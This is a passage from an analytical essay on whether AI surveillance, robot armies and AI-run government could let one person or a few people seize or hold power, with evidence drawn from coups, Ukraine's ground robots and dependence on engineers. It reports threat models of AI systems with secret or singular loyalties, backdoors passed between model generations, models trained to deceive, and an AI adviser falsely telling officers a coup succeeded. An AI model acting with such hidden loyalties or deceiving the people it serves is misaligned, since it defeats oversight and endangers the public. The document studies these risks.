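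That fear depends on what people believe the cameras can do. Anastasopoulos and Lian call this the "panopticon bluff", after a prison design in which inmates never know whether a guard is watching them. Visible failures can expose the bluff. Iran's government installed street cameras to detect women without headscarves, but many women kept defying the dress code. A government can make the threat credible again by punishing a few people conspicuously, as Russia did with the pensioner in Astrakhan.

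### What censorship hides from the censors

Repression may also spoil the software's training data. The political scientist Eddie Yang argues in *The Limits of AI for Authoritarian Control* that people who fear punishment avoid writing what they think, so AI that learns from their posts is trained on few examples of real dissent. Yang finds that its accuracy falls as repression increases, especially in a political crisis, when people begin to say things they had kept to themselves.

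*Fully automated data driven authoritarianism ain’t what it’s cracked up to be* (Farrell, 2023) describes how Yang tested this. Yang took 10 million posts from Weibo, a Chinese social network, and scored them with a model that a Chinese social media company had used to detect politically sensitive material. Training on more Weibo posts barely improved the AI's accuracy, because people had censored those posts too. Training on Chinese-language posts from Twitter, where people wrote more freely, improved it significantly.

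So a dictatorship can partly solve the problem by using data from freer countries, as Yang also argues in *The Authoritarian Data Problem*. The solution is only partial because people abroad do not talk exactly as people in China would if they were free to. Chinese users also keep inventing new puns and euphemisms to avoid detection (Carnegie Endowment, 2026).

Newer language models learn from text from around the world, which may ease the shortage of examples. But China's government requires models on its domestic market to censor their output. The political scientist Molly Roberts says in an interview with Truex in *Will AI Create Permanent Dictatorships?* that a model with built-in censorship may be worse at recognising what the censors want it to find. The security services could use an uncensored model for their own work, so this may not be a serious or lasting obstacle.

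Yang's argument also applies to some kinds of surveillance much more than others. Software needs honest examples to guess people's opinions, but not to match a face to an identity photograph. A ruler may therefore be able to identify nearly everyone who came to a protest without having known that it would happen.

### Who makes the arrests

Surveillance can give a government a name and address, but the government still has to send someone there. *Authoritarian AI's Last-Mile Problem* (Lian, 2026) argues that surveillance does not guarantee enforcement, because the people who carry out a ruler's orders can shirk, disobey or defect. In East Germany, for example, the Stasi had informers throughout the opposition, but the security forces let about 70,000 people march through Leipzig on 9 October 1989, a month before the Berlin Wall opened.

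Software can already do some enforcement by itself, such as canceling a train ticket or stopping a connected car from starting. Weber expects AI agents to do much more of this. In March 2025 Lenovo introduced a city-management system that can carry out decisions as well as suggest them, and chose the Chinese cities of Yichang and Wuyishan to try it first. People still set the system's goals and approve the most important decisions.

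Blocking people's travel is a weaker power than arresting them. In Henan, depositors gathered to protest in July 2022 even though health codes had earlier been used to block their travel, and men in plain clothes broke up the crowd by force. Weber wrote in 2025 that China's police robots could identify suspicious behaviour but were not allowed to arrest anyone. Weber expects that to change, but whether machines could take over the use of force is a separate question from what they can detect.

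Even without robots, surveillance makes disobedience less likely because it lets the ruler give orders that are easier to obey. Four policemen who arrest one organiser at home at night do not have to shoot at a crowd that may include their cousins, and they have no reason to think that the government is about to fall. In the earlier example, a soldier who gave the government a 40 per cent chance of falling refused if his reluctance to do harm, k, was above 4. A policeman who puts that chance at 2 per cent refuses only if k is above 9.7, so one with fairly strong scruples will still make the arrest.

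That advantage disappears once a large crowd has formed. Iran's cameras did not stop protesters from filling the streets in all 31 provinces in January 2026, and the government had to rely on forces willing to shoot. Anastasopoulos and Lian write that the death toll may have exceeded 30,000.

Surveillance therefore reduces the number of people a ruler needs to watch the population, and may reduce the number of troops he needs in most years because fewer revolts begin. It does not reduce the number he needs to put down a revolt that begins anyway. If a nationwide revolt among 10 million people would take 200,000 personnel to put down, a ruler who trusted the cameras enough to cut his forces from 300,000 to 150,000 would save a great deal of money, but he would be 50,000 short when that revolt came, even if all his men obeyed.

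## Replacing soldiers with machines: the argument step by step

A ruler who is 50,000 men short when a revolt comes could make up the difference with machines, if machines can do what soldiers do. Davidson and colleagues go much further. They argue that machines could one day replace soldiers entirely, so that whoever controlled the machines would need hardly any human support. Their argument comes down to five premises and a conclusion:

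1. Rulers need soldiers to stay in power, and plotters need soldiers to seize it.
2. Soldiers can refuse.
3. Machines could do soldiers' work.
4. The machines would obey whoever controls them.
5. Rivalry between states will push armies to deploy the machines.
6. One person or a few people could therefore seize or hold power without wide support.

The history of coups and revolutions supports the argument's claims about soldiers well, but its claims about machines are forecasts. Writing in April 2025, Davidson and colleagues described AI that outperforms the best human experts at weapons design, strategy and hacking, and that can run robots capable of doing a soldier's whole job. They acknowledged that this was far beyond the AI of the time, but noted that many researchers thought it could plausibly arrive within five or ten years.

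Seizing power would take much less automation than holding it. In the AXRP podcast interview *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, Davidson says a coup could succeed if 10 per cent of an army's AI systems were loyal to the plotters and the other 90 per cent did nothing in a constitutional crisis. Dahomey's 60 paratroopers also won because the rest of the army stayed out. Idle machines might suit plotters even better than undecided officers, who can still choose to fight if the coup starts to look weak. But a ruler with no supporters would need machines to do nearly everything in order to govern 10 million people for years.

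### What it means for a machine to be loyal

Coups are very rare in established democracies, partly because soldiers there are loyal to the constitution and expect one another to be. Davidson says in the AXRP interview that an American president who wanted to overthrow the constitution could expect little help from the army. Robots would have no such tradition of loyalty. He thinks it might be entirely legal under current American law to program them to follow the president's instructions, since the president is commander-in-chief.

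Davidson and colleagues would say such a machine has singular loyalty, meaning that it openly obeys one person or a small group above the law or the institution it serves. They do not expect this by default, because lawmakers and the public would press for military AI that follows the law. But leaders have an interest in obedient machines, and it is hard to specify in advance what a robot should do when a president and a court disagree about what the law requires. Whether engineers could build machines that refuse unlawful orders is a separate question.

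Davidson and colleagues also worry about secret loyalty, where an AI system appears to serve an institution but works for someone else, as a spy does. Unlike a spy, such a system can be copied, so a company could supply an army with thousands of them.

Soldiers decide separately whether to obey, even though they watch one another, so a doubtful order usually leads some to refuse and others to comply. A ruler with soldiers to spare can survive some refusals. Robots running the same software would probably all obey the order or all refuse it, so the ruler would face either no refusals or the refusal of the whole force. Which of these happened would depend on choices that engineers had made years before.

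### Too few fingers on the button

Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, made a similar argument in his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, much of which the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *On The Adolescence of Technology*. Amodei wrote that dictators today need people to carry out their orders, and that people "often have limits in how inhumane they are willing to be". A dictator with AI would not face those limits. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO warns democracies must protect themselves from their own AI*, his main concern about autonomous weapons was that there would be too few "fingers on the button". A handful of people might operate an army of drones without anyone else's cooperation.

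In his version, an army of drones could be dangerous even if the machines were loyal to a lawful chain of command, because the chain has so few people in it. Suppose an unlawful order goes ahead only if every commander involved agrees, and each independently has a 30 per cent chance of refusing. With ten commanders, the order goes ahead about 3 per cent of the time (0.7¹⁰ ≈ 0.03). With two, it goes ahead 49 per cent of the time, and with one, 70 per cent. Real commanders influence one another, so ten would offer less protection than this calculation suggests, but probably still much more than one.

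Mowshowitz concludes more broadly from the essay that the foundations of democracy may stop working by default once a state no longer needs many people willing to carry out its will. That is possible, but the history of weapons gives it only weak support, since many rulers depended on huge conscript armies and still gave the conscripts no say in government.

### Whether rivalry will force armies to deploy such machines

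In February 2026 Amodei's company, Anthropic, refused to let the Pentagon use its models for domestic mass surveillance or for weapons that fire without any human involvement. The Pentagon insisted on being free to use them for any lawful purpose, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth declared the company a supply chain risk, which restricts military contractors' business with it.

In an interview a few hours later (CBS News, *Read the full transcript of our interview with Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei*), Amodei described an army of 10 million drones coordinated by one person or a small group, and said the country needed to discuss "who is holding the button and who can say no". But he did not oppose such weapons outright. He thought AI was not yet nearly reliable enough for them, but that the United States might need them because its adversaries would have them. Anthropic had offered to help develop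 prototypes. The pressure of rivalry is probably strong if someone who fears these weapons thinks his country may have to build them.

General Dan Caine, the most senior American officer, seems to agree. He expects autonomous weapons to be a "key part" of US warfare (Defense One, 2026). DroneXL (2026), a trade publication, lists several American programmes, including a secret Pentagon contest to build swarms of drones that take spoken orders, and argues that the United States has to match whatever China's army does. Ukraine has a more immediate reason to replace soldiers with machines, because Russia has far more soldiers.

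Rivalry explains why armies want machines that can fight other armies, but it is less clear that rivalry would put those machines under one person's control. A general who worries about enemy hackers has good reason to avoid a single point of command, since whoever captured it would control the whole force. Rulers who fear their own officers often keep their best weapons away from the front, as Syria did with its new tanks in 1973. Davidson and colleagues reply that armies cut corners in a crisis. If a government thinks it is about to lose a war, the risk of a coup may seem remote.

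A dictator may have reason to buy armed robots even without a foreign rival. If he fears crowds more than invasion, machines that will fire on a crowd are worth having for that purpose alone.

### Four routes to power through military AI

Davidson and colleagues describe four ways someone might use military AI to take power. They differ in who could attempt them and how much automation each would require.

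The simplest route is a command structure that favours one person. In one of their scenarios, an army buys robots in a hurry as tension with a rival state rises. The engineers train the robots to follow both the law and the head of state, but nobody decides which takes priority if the two conflict. Nobody needs to be planning a coup when the robots arrive, but a later leader finds that they will obey an illegal order. This seems the most plausible route, because it requires only carelessness and a leader who already has formal authority over the army.

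Secret loyalty is more likely to serve someone at the company that develops the AI. If AI systems do most of the work of building their successors, a hidden loyalty in one generation could pass to the next and eventually reach the army. Davidson and colleagues wrote in 2025 that researchers could already train models to deceive their users, but that the deception was basic and easy to discover. They also cite an experiment in which teams of auditors looked for a model's hidden objective. The teams that could examine the training data found it, but a team that could only question the model did not. An army's protection against hidden loyalties may therefore depend on how much its suppliers let outsiders examine.

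Hackers might also take over machines that the army had set up properly. Davidson and colleagues think this could work on a large scale if one company's AI had designed most of an army's systems, because those systems might share the same weaknesses. The attackers would need to control only some of the machines if they could switch off the rest. Such an attack looks more credible now that OpenAI's latest models have broken into Britain's hardest simulated network. However, nobody was defending that network, and armies can use the same models to find and repair their own weaknesses.

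The last route is a hidden build-up of force, in which someone with far better AI than everyone else designs and manufactures weapons. It is the only one of the four that does not require the army to have deployed robots already, but it requires the most advanced technology. Building an army has always been slow and visible because it takes many workers, any of whom might talk, so the factories would have to run almost without people. They would still have to buy materials, electricity and many motors and batteries from someone. Ukraine has built large numbers of robots, but with government money and the open help of a whole industry.

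Davidson and colleagues see a danger in AI advisers as well as in military robots. If most officers came to rely on one AI adviser, whoever controlled it could use it to tell them all at once that a coup had already succeeded. In Singh's account, officers backed the side they expected to win, so false reports from an adviser they trusted might sway them as broadcasts from a captured radio station once did. Such a coup would require no robots, but it would still depend on human soldiers.

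### What machines do in Ukraine

The best evidence on whether machines can do soldiers' work comes from Ukraine. Ukrainian ground robots carried out fewer than 3,000 missions in October 2025. By March 2026 they were carrying out more than 9,000 a month, and 167 military units were using them, according to KATC's *Ukraine's ground robots now running 9,000 missions a month*. UNITED24 Media's *Ukraine’s Ground Robots Just Passed 25,000 Missions a Month* reports that the monthly number passed 25,000 in August. It has roughly tripled every five months. Along a front of about 1,200 kilometres, 25,000 missions a month is about two a day for every three kilometres.

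Much of this work is carrying supplies forward and bringing wounded soldiers back, but robots also fight. In late 2025 a single robot with a machine gun held a position for 45 days with no soldiers beside it. Kirichenko (2026), in *Ukraine’s robot army will be crucial in 2026*, reports that it needed maintenance and reloading every 48 hours, or about 22 visits to a mechanic. The Jerusalem Post's *Behind the killer robots of Ukraine's new warfare 'revolution'* quotes a description of such a robot as "a hunk of iron sent to do the job". It needs no food, water or shelter, but people still have to charge, load and repair it.

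*‘Robots don’t bleed’* (Kottasová, Tarasova-Markina and Butenko, 2026) describes two Russian soldiers who surrendered to ground robots and drones in the summer of 2025, while the pilot sat miles away. The Ukrainian commander believes this was the first time machines had stormed a position and taken prisoners without infantry, though that is hard to confirm.

Larger attacks have not always gone so well. In the autumn of 2026 Ukraine sent 28 armed robots and no soldiers against Russian lines, and Russian drones defeated them. Axe (2026), in *Ukraine just sent 28 armed robots at Russian lines with zero soldiers*, thinks the failure will not matter much, because Ukrainian factories are making tens of thousands of such machines and a later attack may succeed. An unarmed crowd has no drones, so this defeat is weak evidence of how robots would do against protesters. It is more relevant to a country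 like Myanmar, where rebels do have drones.

A person steers most of these machines and decides when they shoot, so they are not autonomous weapons. But software is taking over some tasks. In November 2026 a Ukrainian robot drove itself almost 20 kilometres along a route that troops had scanned with a laser. Mukhina (2026) explains in *Ukrainian troops scan the route with a laser, build a 3D map* that this left its crew free to watch for mines and Russian drones.

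Experts disagree about how far machines can replace soldiers. Livingstone (2026), in *‘We don’t have infantry’*, writes that machines increasingly hold Ukraine's front line. Robert Tollast of the Royal United Services Institute, a British research organisation, told Kottasová and colleagues that ground robots would probably struggle to hold territory, and compared using them alone to using tanks without infantry. Mint's *Unmanned frontline* reports that robots have trouble with difficult terrain and that factories cannot yet make enough of them, so armies will still need people for many tasks.

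Andrii Biletskyi, who commands Ukraine's Third Army Corps, wants robots to replace about a third of his frontline troops by the end of 2026. He says infantry now performs only about 10 per cent of the tasks it did before drones became widespread. Machines have moved people away from the front much faster than they have removed them from the army. Ukraine's army has not shrunk by anywhere near 90 per cent, because many of the infantry's tasks went to other soldiers who fly drones, drive robots and repair them.

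### What machines do at home

Police have rarely used armed robots. In July 2016, after a gunman shot five police officers dead in Dallas, police killed him with an explosive charge carried by a remote-controlled robot. Drones have become more common. When farmers marched on Delhi in February 2024, police in the Indian state of Haryana used drones to drop tear gas on them, and some of the farmers flew kites to try to bring the drones down. The police still relied on concrete barriers and large numbers of officers to keep the farmers from crossing the state border.

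Some police robots have saved no labour. New York's police tested a wheeled patrol robot in the Times Square subway station in 2023. It could not climb stairs, officers accompanied it on its rounds, and the police withdrew it after a few months.

AI may soon let police drones operate more independently. In Project Pilot, Anthropic tested AI models on flying a drone through an office to find and follow a particular person. The drone had to work out its location from its camera, fly to another room, identify the person from a photograph of their face, and follow them at a steady distance. A machine would need the same skills to track a protest organiser through a building, but it would also need some way to act against the organiser after finding them.

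Policing differs from war most in the tasks it involves. Soldiers in a hostile city spend much of their time searching homes, checking papers, guarding prisoners and protecting repair crews, and they need to do most of this without killing anyone. Machines can watch a street or guard a gate quite well, but they are much worse at opening a locked flat, telling a suspect from his brother, or carrying a man who has gone limp.

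The two Russian prisoners show that a machine can make people move if they believe it will otherwise kill them. In a war that threat is credible, because drones kill soldiers every day. If a thousand unarmed people test the threat by sitting down in a square, the ruler must either have the machines shoot them or let them stay, and letting them stay shows everyone else that the machines won't shoot. Quigley made much the same point about guns.

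Somebody still has to order the machines to shoot, and with a remote-controlled robot somebody also has to pull the trigger. An operator may find that easier than a soldier in the street would, because nobody can hurt him and he can't hear the crowd. In the earlier example, a soldier who lost 4 by shooting at people he did not want to harm refused once he put the government's chance of falling above 40 per cent. If distance cut that loss to 1, he would obey until he put the chance above 60 per cent. Remote control might therefore make refusal less likely even where it does not reduce the number of people who could refuse.

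### How many people the machines would need

The example of a country of 10 million people shows how much all this could change the required force. At 20 security personnel per 1,000 inhabitants, a nationwide revolt would take 200,000 people to put down. Let a be the share of their work that machines can do, and s the number of staff the machines need for each soldier they replace. The ruler then needs

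people = 200,000 × (1 − a + s × a)

The term 1 − a covers the work that people still do themselves, and s × a covers the operators, mechanics and other staff the machines need.

| Share of work done by machines (a) | s = 0.05 | s = 0.5 | s = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 105,000 | 150,000 | 200,000 |
| 90% | 29,000 | 110,000 | 200,000 |
| 99% | 11,900 | 101,000 | 200,000 |

If each machine needs as many staff as the soldiers it replaces, the ruler needs as many people as before, however capable the machines are. If it needs half as many, the ruler still needs at least 100,000 people, even when machines do 99 per cent of the work. The number of people needed to look after the machines therefore matters as much as what the machines can do, though writers who imagine robot armies usually concentrate on what they can do.

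In 2011 the United States Air Force estimated that keeping one Reaper drone over a target around the clock took about 180 people, including those who maintained the aircraft and studied the video. A small ground robot needs far fewer. Suppose one robot replaces six soldiers who would have held a checkpoint in shifts. Three operators take turns controlling it, and a mechanic keeps it charged, loaded and repaired. With the robot, four people do the work of six, so s is about 0.67. If machines did 90 per cent of the work on these terms, the ruler would need 140,000 people.

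Now suppose that better software lets each operator watch ten robots. The three operators then cover ten checkpoints, so each checkpoint takes 0.3 operators and one mechanic. That lowers s to about 0.22 and the total to 59,000. Further software improvements would save few more staff, because most of those remaining are mechanics. To need fewer mechanics, the ruler would need robots that last longer or can repair one another.

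A force of 29,000 is still far larger than one person or a small group. It includes 20,000 people doing what machines cannot do and 9,000 looking after the machines. Even if the machines needed no staff, they would have to do 99.95 per cent of the work before the number fell to 100. Davidson and colleagues' argument is consistent with this, because they assume AI that can do physical as well as mental work, including building and maintaining robots. They cite a rough estimate that a humanoid robot costs $18 an hour to run, which could fall below $1 with mass production. But their strongest conclusion about holding power depends on AI having these abilities, and nothing in Ukraine comes close to that yet.

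Much less automation could still make a ruler a good deal safer, because he could be choosier about whom he trusts. Suppose he belongs to a minority that makes up 12 per cent of the population, as Syria's Alawites did. In a country of 10 million with Syria's age structure, that minority would include about 137,000 men aged 20 to 39, too few for a force of 200,000. If he needed only 29,000, about one in five of these men would be enough, and he would not have to arm anyone else. With s at 0.5, he would need 110,000, or four in five of them, which is hardly realistic. The ruler would still depend on those he chose, and some of them might be very hard to replace.

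A ruler could also get by with an ordinary army. At the usual ratio of troops to population, an army of 60,000 could control only 3 million people. If machines cut the number of soldiers needed for the whole country to 29,000, the same army could put down a nationwide revolt even if half its members refused to take part, as long as those who stayed included the soldiers the ruler needed.

All these figures depend on the ratio of 20 per 1,000, which was uncertain even for human soldiers. Nobody knows the equivalent ratio for machines. Robots don't sleep, so one robot may stand guard for as many hours as several men. But people may resist machines more fiercely than they would resist soldiers they could talk to, in which case the ruler would need more machines.

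### Whether force alone can hold a country

The objection that winning battles does not make people accept a government applies to robot armies too. Robots are no better than soldiers at persuading people to cooperate, and a modern economy produces little for a ruler whose subjects hide their income, sabotage power lines and stay away from work. If the ruler kills or expels these subjects instead, he has few people left to govern.

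The objection has considerable historical support. Kapp's troops took Berlin in 1920, but he couldn't govern because too few clerks cooperated. In the AXRP interview, Davidson mentions a military government in Ghana that became so unpopular across society that it eventually handed power back to civilians. He accepts that governments have needed this kind of cooperation, but expects sufficiently powerful AI to replace the people who withhold it.

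The usual reply is that a ruler who gets his income from mines, oil and automated factories may care little whether anyone else works or pays tax. Davidson and colleagues compare this to the "resource curse", in which governments that live off natural resources tend to become less accountable to their citizens. Taxes on AI companies could weaken accountability in a similar way.

Such a ruler would also have much less to guard. Suppose he gives up most of the country and holds only the capital's government district, a port and a few mines, with 500,000 people living in and around them. At 20 per 1,000, he needs 10,000 personnel. If machines do 90 per cent of the work with s at 0.05, he needs 1,450. Giving up territory reduces the number of personnel more than the machines do, and together they cut it from 200,000 to about the size of a large regiment.

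Angola's government came fairly close to living this way during the civil war of 1975 to 2002. It paid for its army largely with oil, much of it from offshore wells, and survived for decades while rebels held much of the interior, though tens of thousands of Cuban soldiers helped it until 1991.

Resources on land are harder to protect. The Panguna copper mine on the island of Bougainville once supplied a large part of Papua New Guinea's export income. In 1988 local landowners who wanted compensation for the damage the mine had done began blowing up its equipment and power pylons. The government sent police and then soldiers, but the mine closed in May 1989 and stayed shut for decades. The rebels didn't need to defeat the army, because they could attack any pylon and the army had to guard them all.

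Cheap drones and sensors might have protected Panguna's power line better than soldiers did, but drones might also have helped the rebels, as they have in Myanmar. The outcome would depend largely on whether the mine needed local workers and whether the ruler was prepared to drive away everyone living nearby. A ruler who only wanted the copper might find it cheaper to pay the landowners. So the objection is strongest against a ruler who wants his subjects to be productive and is reluctant to kill them.

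It is much weaker against a ruler who would accept a massacre. Mass killing has usually required many willing people, and rulers have not always been able to find them. Critics are probably right that killing on that scale would seldom leave a ruler better off. But human soldiers have also restrained rulers who did not care whether they would be better off, or were too frightened or angry to think it through, and a machine that obeyed every order would remove that restraint.

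## The people a ruler with automated forces would still need

A machine that obeyed every order would still need people to repair it, update its software and tell the ruler whether it was working. The political scientist Seva Gunitsky and the security expert Bruce Schneier (2026) therefore argue in Foreign Affairs that a dictator who replaces soldiers and officials with AI will come to depend on the engineers who run it, a much smaller group whose work is too technical for him to check. They call these engineers digital praetorians, after the guard that protected Rome's emperors and killed several of them.

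If they are right, nobody can rule through machines alone. But a ruler who needs only a few hundred engineers may still ignore everyone else, so it matters who the engineers are and what they would want in return.

### Watching officials or replacing them

Dictators who prefer loyal mediocrities to able officers tend to choose their officials the same way, so they govern badly. *Why Did Putin Invade Ukraine?*, a formal model of dictatorship, suggests that the problem is self-reinforcing. Repression makes a dictator safer for now but gives him more to lose later, so he cares more about loyalty and less about competence, and his decisions get worse.

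AI seems to offer a solution, because a dictator could use it to watch his subordinates more closely or to do their jobs. Gunitsky calls these uses monitoring and substitution.

China has monitored its officials with a system called Zero Trust, which compared more than 150 government databases for signs that they were stealing or favouring their relatives. It flagged 8,700 officials, but in 2019 local governments began to abandon it under pressure from the officials it watched. Beijing could presumably have overruled the local governments, so its leaders may have decided that catching more corrupt officials was not worth a quarrel with the people who run the country from day to day. They might be less willing to give up software that looked for disloyalty.

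Nagawa (2026) argues in *Will AI Surveillance End Bureaucratic Autonomy?* that autocrats will use AI surveillance to root out officials who protect democracy by stalling, leaking or refusing to cooperate, unless democracies give these officials new legal protections. The danger is probably greatest for those who stall quietly. The civil servants who would not work for Wolfgang Kapp in Berlin in 1920 refused openly, so he would have learned little from surveillance, and he still would have had no one to replace them.

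AI might have supplied the replacements. Margarita Simonyan, who runs the Russian state broadcaster RT, says that some of its presenters do not exist, so they need no salary and nobody will arrest them. They also won't protest on air, as Marina Ovsyannikova did in March 2022 when she walked onto a live Russian news programme with an anti-war sign. Russia's digital development minister said in 2025 that AI could replace about half of the country's officials. In 2026 the prime minister of the United Arab Emirates announced that AI agents would take over half of the federal government's operations within two years. Both figures are ambitions, and governments often miss such targets.

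### Engineers as a palace guard

The engineers who ran such a government would decide which warnings reached the ruler and in what form. In June 2023 Yevgeny Prigozhin, the head of the Wagner mercenary company, sent an armed column towards Moscow, and President Vladimir Putin relied on his security services to tell him what was happening. Gunitsky imagines a similar revolt in which the warnings come through software. Engineers who had made a deal with the challenger could delay the alerts by a few hours, which might be long enough to decide a coup.

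The ruler would find it hard to tell this kind of sabotage from an ordinary fault. A soldier who deliberately misses deprives the government of one soldier, but an engineer could leave the whole government unable to see what was happening while appearing to work hard on repairs.

A small staff can therefore be less reliable than a large one, even if its members are just as loyal. Suppose a ruler's automated forces depend on 20 teams. Each team runs something essential, such as communications or power, and can halt the whole system. In a crisis, each has a 2 per cent chance of refusing to work, whatever the others do. The chance that all 20 obey is 0.98²⁰, or about 67 per cent, so the chance that at least one refuses is about 33 per cent.

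The same rate of refusal would hardly affect a ruler who had 300,000 soldiers and needed 200,000 of them. About 6,000 would refuse, and he could spare 100,000.

As a precaution, a ruler could give each team a backup that can take over its work. How much this helps depends on whether the backup decides independently.

| Arrangement | Chance that refusals halt the system |
|---|---|
| 20 teams without backups | 33% |
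| Each team has a backup that decides independently | 0.8% |
| Each team has a backup that also refuses half the time when the main team does | 18% |

The last row is probably more realistic. An order that horrifies one team is likely to horrify its backup, and if one team refuses because it thinks the ruler is about to fall, the other has probably heard the same rumours.

Backups also double the number of teams with access to the system, which gives the ruler the same guardianship dilemma with engineers that rulers have had with generals. Suppose each team has a separate 2 per cent chance of using its access to help a rival of the ruler, and that one such team could do fatal damage. The chance of a betrayal is 33 per cent with 20 teams and 55 per cent with 40. The ruler could require two teams to approve every important change, but then either of them could block an urgent repair.

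Keeping spare staff costs less than keeping complete backup teams, but the spare staff need to know the system well enough to take over quickly. Russia's government seems to have worried about running out of such people. When computer specialists began to leave the country after the invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, it let technology workers defer conscription, exempted their firms from taxes and subsidised their mortgages. It also excused technology workers from the mobilisation that September. Gunitsky and Schneier argue that an autocrat cannot know which engineers he will need and cannot train new ones quickly, so he has to keep the whole profession content.

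But Russia's banks and factories also needed programmers, so these favours are only weak evidence that engineers had any hold over Putin. The specialists' main threat was to leave, and in return for staying they got money and safety but no say over the war.

### Whether engineers would protect anyone else

Selectorate theory would predict that outcome, since a ruler who depends on a small group can afford to reward its members privately. If the 20 teams have ten members each, the ruler has to satisfy 200 engineers, and paying each of them $1 million a year would cost $200 million. An army of 200,000 would cost $1 billion a year even if each soldier earned only $5,000. The ruler could therefore pay each engineer 200 times as much as a soldier and still cut his wage bill by 80%.

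Engineers may also have less sympathy for a crowd than conscripts do. Two hundred well-paid specialists in a guarded compound would be less typical of the population than an army of conscripts, and they might never see the people their machines were shooting at. So a ruler could still depend on others while the public lost most of the protection that this dependence used to give it.

The engineers do have an advantage over soldiers, because 200 colleagues can reach an agreement more easily than 200,000 strangers. Each engineer also affects the outcome enough to make Tullock's argument for staying at home much weaker. They could be a serious threat to the ruler if they cared about something other than money.

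Technicians came close to stopping Venezuela's government. In December 2002 managers and technical staff at the state oil company went on strike to force out President Hugo Chávez. Many employees of Intesa, the mostly American-owned firm that ran the company's computers, joined them. Oil production fell from about 3 million barrels a day to well under 1 million. But the army stayed loyal, and the government found enough retired and sympathetic workers to restart the wells. The strike collapsed after about two months, and Chávez fired some 18,000 of the oil company's employees.

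The technicians did enormous damage but could not remove a president who had soldiers and could wait them out. Engineers who ran an automated army would be in a stronger position, because the ruler would have no other force to protect him while he looked for replacements. A careful ruler would therefore keep some human troops who did not depend on the engineers, just as many rulers keep a second army to guard against the first.

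### Foreign suppliers

Most dictatorships cannot build advanced AI themselves and will have to rent it from abroad, so Gunitsky thinks many of the new praetorians will be foreigners. The UAE's largest AI project, for example, is a data centre in Abu Dhabi that it is building with OpenAI. OpenAI and another American company, Oracle, will operate it.

Foreign guards are an old precaution against coups. In 2011 Abu Dhabi's crown prince paid a company belonging to Erik Prince, the founder of the security firm Blackwater, about half a billion dollars to form a foreign battalion that could put down revolts. A foreign engineer working on a ruler's automated forces would be as unlikely as a foreign guard to seize the throne.

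The greater risk is that the engineer's employer withdraws the service. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from using Anthropic's two most advanced models, and the company switched both models off for everyone until the government lifted the order on 30 June. A ruler whose police relied on such models might have been unable to use them for weeks, perhaps during a revolt.

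This gives a good deal of power to Washington but not necessarily to the ruler's subjects, because a foreign supplier restrains repression only when its own government wants it to. The United States kept its naval base in Bahrain after the monarchy crushed the 2011 protests, and it might well keep supplying AI to a useful ally that shot at a crowd.

A ruler can also reduce the risk by renting from several countries, or by downloading an open-weight model that no supplier can switch off remotely. He would still need chips, spare parts and people who understood the model. He would also have to protect the data centre and its power lines, which rebels could attack as landowners attacked the pylons at Panguna.

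### Whether AI could maintain itself

All of this assumes that AI will keep needing human engineers. Davidson and colleagues think it may eventually not need them, and that after a coup AI systems could replace even the new ruler's loyal supporters. If AI took over the work of 15 of the 20 teams and never refused, the chance that at least one human team would refuse would fall from 33 per cent to about 10 per cent. With only one human team left, it would be 2 per cent.

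Gunitsky doubts that AI systems will run themselves in the foreseeable future, although a prominent AI researcher told him in the summer of 2026 that they soon would. AI can already do some long technical tasks alone. The OpenAI models that broke into Britain's hardest simulated network did so without human help, and the better one typically took about 15 hours.

But nobody was defending that network, and a ruler's AI would have to keep working for years while opponents looked for new ways to fool his cameras or jam his drones. Hardware would still break. The machine-gun robot that held a position in Ukraine for 45 days needed a mechanic every two days.

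Even if an AI needed no repairs, the ruler would still have trouble checking its work, because it is hard to know whether a surveillance system has missed a plot. If he cannot judge his engineers' work, he cannot judge the work of an AI that replaces them. He could have a second AI inspect the first, but two AIs built by the same company might share a fault or a hidden loyalty.

If one team of ten engineers can run everything, it is unlikely to refuse orders, but it can do whatever all 20 teams could once have done together. The ruler would need to be one of the ten or trust them completely. So the number of engineers could fall a long way, perhaps quite soon, but there is much less reason to think it will reach zero.

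### Strikes and lost revenue

Rulers also depend on people who don't handle weapons or computer systems. Workers produce what the state needs, and taxes on their wages and spending pay for its forces. Refusing to work is usually safer than confronting troops, because people can stay at home and a government can't easily arrest everyone who fails to turn up.

A strike reduces the government's income and may stop the trains and telephones that the security forces rely on. It also shows how many people oppose the ruler, which can persuade soldiers that he is about to fall.

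Iran's oil workers had all these effects in the autumn of 1978. Within weeks their strikes cut production from nearly 6 million barrels a day to about 1.5 million, in a country whose government depended largely on oil revenue. The shah left in January 1979. Huge crowds and growing desertion from the army also helped bring him down, but the strikes show that a ruler who needs little tax from most of his subjects may still need the few tens of thousands who work in one industry.

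Davidson and colleagues argue that a new ruler could make strikes and civil disobedience ineffective by replacing the strikers with AI. That seems plausible for clerks and accountants, but oil workers would probably be harder to replace because machines would have to do the physical work as well. A strike would still show how many people opposed the ruler, but this would help his opponents less if his forces were machines that would not switch sides when he seemed to be losing.

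The effect on taxes can be just as large. Suppose a government gets 80 per cent of its revenue from taxes on wages and household spending, and 20 per cent from mines. If half the population stops working and paying taxes, the government loses 40 per cent of its revenue and may soon have trouble paying its soldiers. If automation reverses the proportions, so that 80 per cent comes from mines and AI companies, the same protest would reduce revenue by only 10 per cent.

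Oil-rich states give some idea of what might follow. A government that lives on income such as oil revenue, which political scientists call a rentier state, does not have to bargain with taxpayers and can use the money to keep important groups loyal. In *Tearing at the Seams?*, a review of research on democracy and automation, von Knebel (2026) adds that wealthy people may accept democracy if they can move their money abroad when voters raise taxes too far. The owner of an oil field cannot move it, so he has more to fear from voters.

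Some scholars dispute that oil props up dictators. In *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011), Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo followed countries over very long periods and found no general tendency for resource wealth to make them more autocratic. Norway was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one. The evidence best fits the view that outside income helps a dictator avoid concessions but does not by itself turn a democracy into a dictatorship.

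Even very rich rulers have paid to keep their citizens from rebelling. When revolts spread through the Arab world in 2011, Saudi Arabia's government hardly needed its citizens' taxes, but it still had reason to fear an uprising. It promised them about $130 billion in housing, jobs and other benefits.

### Gradual disempowerment

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) extends this argument to every state, including democracies. It argues that governments have served their citizens reasonably well because they needed them to produce wealth and staff the state. Elections help, but even a dictatorship has had to keep enough people willing to work for it. If AI does the work better and more cheaply, governments lose much of their reason to educate people or listen to them.

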